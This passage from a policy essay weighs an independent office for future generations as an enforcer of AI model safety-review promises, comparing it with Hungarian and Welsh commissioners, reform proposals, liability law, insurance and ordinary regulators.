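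A power to demand documents isn't enough for the first of these, because the office can only demand a document it knows exists. It would be better to make developers send the results of the agreed test to the office and the ministry on the same day. The office could then spot a score above 50 with no review without an investigation, much as a missed deadline is visible in Hawaii's spreadsheet. It would have to keep the details secret, since a full account of what a dangerous model can do might help someone misuse it. But it could publish the score, the date and whether a review had taken place.

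Technical staff are expensive. Ten engineers at £150,000 each, much less than leading AI companies pay, would cost the office £1.5 million a year, almost the whole budget of the Welsh Commissioner. The office could save money by borrowing staff from a government testing institute, but that institute would probably answer to the minister the office might have to take to court.

The right to go to court can be narrow. An office that could ask a judge only whether the law required a review, and whether one had taken place, would not be making AI policy. Such a right should also worry politicians less than the power of Israel's commissioner, who could delay any bill that touched on the future. Using it would still annoy the government when a large company was pressing for a quick decision.

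A proxy's funding and survival are harder to guarantee. Hungary's law put the ombudsmen's costs in a separate chapter of the state budget, but the 2012 merger showed that no ordinary law can protect an office from a party able to rewrite the constitution. The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011) now requires a single Commissioner to pay special attention to several matters, including the interests of future generations and the rights of children and national minorities.

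One possible improvement is to include the office in the international commitment itself. Each government at the summit would promise to keep an independent body with access to the test results and a fixed minimum budget. A government could still close it, but other countries would notice immediately, whereas they might never hear about a skipped review. This depends on other countries caring, and Dai's work suggests that they often do little about violations, but closing the office would at least be an obvious breach they could object to.

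### Proposals already in print

Worries about technology are part of the case for creating such an office. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan (2018) start with global catastrophic risks, particularly from new technology, and ask how British policy-making could take account of the people who would suffer from them. They compare institutions in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales to find out why some lasted and others didn't. Their work is associated with an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal body in which members of both houses discuss long-term problems.

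A group like that can invite a minister to a meeting and ask about AI reviews. It has no right to an answer, and in the invented example its members wouldn't know what to ask. But it is easy to set up because it costs very little and doesn't threaten anyone. It could also help persuade parliament to create something stronger.

*Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by Tyler John and William MacAskill, goes further. It argues that governments are badly designed for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and proposes four reforms: research institutions inside government, "posterity impact assessments" of proposed policies, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a separate house of the legislature for future generations.

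These reforms are mostly meant to improve decisions before a government takes them. Only the impact assessment would have much effect on the minister's letter, and only if the law required one for a decision about a single company. A house for future generations could block a bad AI bill but not the letter, which isn't a bill. Ekeli's delaying minority has the same gap. John and MacAskill weren't designing an enforcer, but a country could adopt all four of their reforms and still have nobody whose job was to notice the missing review.

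Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed about 500 law professors for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021) and found that they wanted the law to protect future people much more than it currently does. The sample is large, but professors interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Law professors also don't have to decide which present-day interests should give way. The Senedd committee's 2026 recommendation that Wales consider letting its Commissioner start legal challenges is more modest, but it came from politicians who might have to live with the results.

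### Who would the office end up working for?

The companies have the strongest reason to influence the office. It would hire engineers from them and depend on them for data, and its staff might hope to work for them later, an incentive that future people can't offer. An inspector who has lunch with a developer's safety team every month may come to accept that a score of 54 is close enough to a limit of 50.

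Rules can reduce this danger. Hungary's law barred anyone who had been a member of parliament, a minister or a party employee in the previous four years from becoming ombudsman, and it barred the ombudsman from holding a senior company post while in office. The law was aimed mainly at politicians. An AI office would need to apply the same four-year rule to developers' employees, at least for its senior posts, though this would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. Giving the office less discretion would also help, because an official can hide leniency more easily when judging whether a company took "adequate precautions" than when checking whether a review happened.

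A second worry, a version of Karnein's, is that the proxy could choose which future to defend. One commissioner might think that people in 2080 would want AI research to stop, while another might think they would want it to speed up, because every year of delay postpones cures for diseases that would kill them.

An enforcer mostly avoids this problem, because the promise already requires a review for any model above 50 points. A commissioner who thinks the threshold is too low can say so, but still has to enforce it. The office would keep some discretion, since it couldn't pursue every breach, and it could use that discretion to go after companies it disliked. Such bias would be harder to hide if the office published its reasons for dropping a case and let other groups bring the case instead.

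### What if the developer leaves?

A company that faces a four-month delay might rent computers in another country and train its next model there, without moving its headquarters. The promise in the example covers only training on the government's own territory, so the company could create the same danger from abroad without breaking it. If enough companies did this, the country would lose jobs and tax revenue, and the office would have nobody left to inspect.

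How serious this is depends mostly on how many countries have made the promise. Moving wouldn't help if every country with large enough data centres had signed, but if only one had, its office would protect future people from a small part of the risk. The judge in Hunt's case made the same point when she observed that other companies could carry on in Hawaii without OpenAI.

If a developer threatens to move abroad, a government can improve its position by requiring a review before anyone sells a powerful model in its territory, wherever the model was trained. This works best for a large market such as the European Union, since a developer might simply stop selling in a small one. The review also wouldn't cover a model that the developer uses only inside its own laboratory, where a system that does AI research might be most dangerous. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness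 to move, and a government that gives in to the first threat will probably face many more. Making a threat is easy, but moving requires finding enough chips and electricity elsewhere and persuading staff to accept the new arrangement.

### Lawsuits after the event, and ordinary regulators

Liability law already punishes companies for the harm they cause, so some people would rather rely on it than create an office for future generations. It can act quickly once there are victims. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, brought thirty complaints against OpenAI and Sam Altman. They could say what had happened to them and when. Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it, and nobody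 has to agree on a threshold in advance.

However, a company can't pay more in damages than it has, and if a disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to award them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skipping the review adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does £50 trillion of damage. On average, that costs the world £5 billion. But a developer worth £500 billion can lose only that amount, so the risk costs its shareholders just £50 million on average. If the four-month delay would cost the developer £100 million, it does better financially by skipping the review, even if it is certain that a court would hold it liable.

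Insurance normally covers damages that are too large for one company to pay, and insurers charge more for risky behaviour. But in a November 2026 filing quoted in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned potential investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggests that courts could award extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that companies would pay for the uninsurable risk while they still could. Incidents such as the Medicare breach could give courts a chance to try this. The approach does less about a danger that produces no small accidents first, and it would not have stopped the training run in the example, because nobody had been hurt.

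An ordinary AI regulator would do better than liability law here. It could inspect laboratories, employ engineers and refuse permission for a training run. It would also protect living people, who can vote, unlike future generations, and might be willing to pay for it. For most breaches by companies, a regulator would probably be more useful than a commissioner for future generations.

But in the example the developer honestly reported the score to the government, and the minister told it to go ahead. A regulator that took instructions from that minister would have received the same letter and done nothing. A legally independent regulator with a duty to insist on the review could have refused, which would have made a special office for future people unnecessary. If the regulator also gave way, someone outside it would need to know the score and have the right to take the regulator to court.
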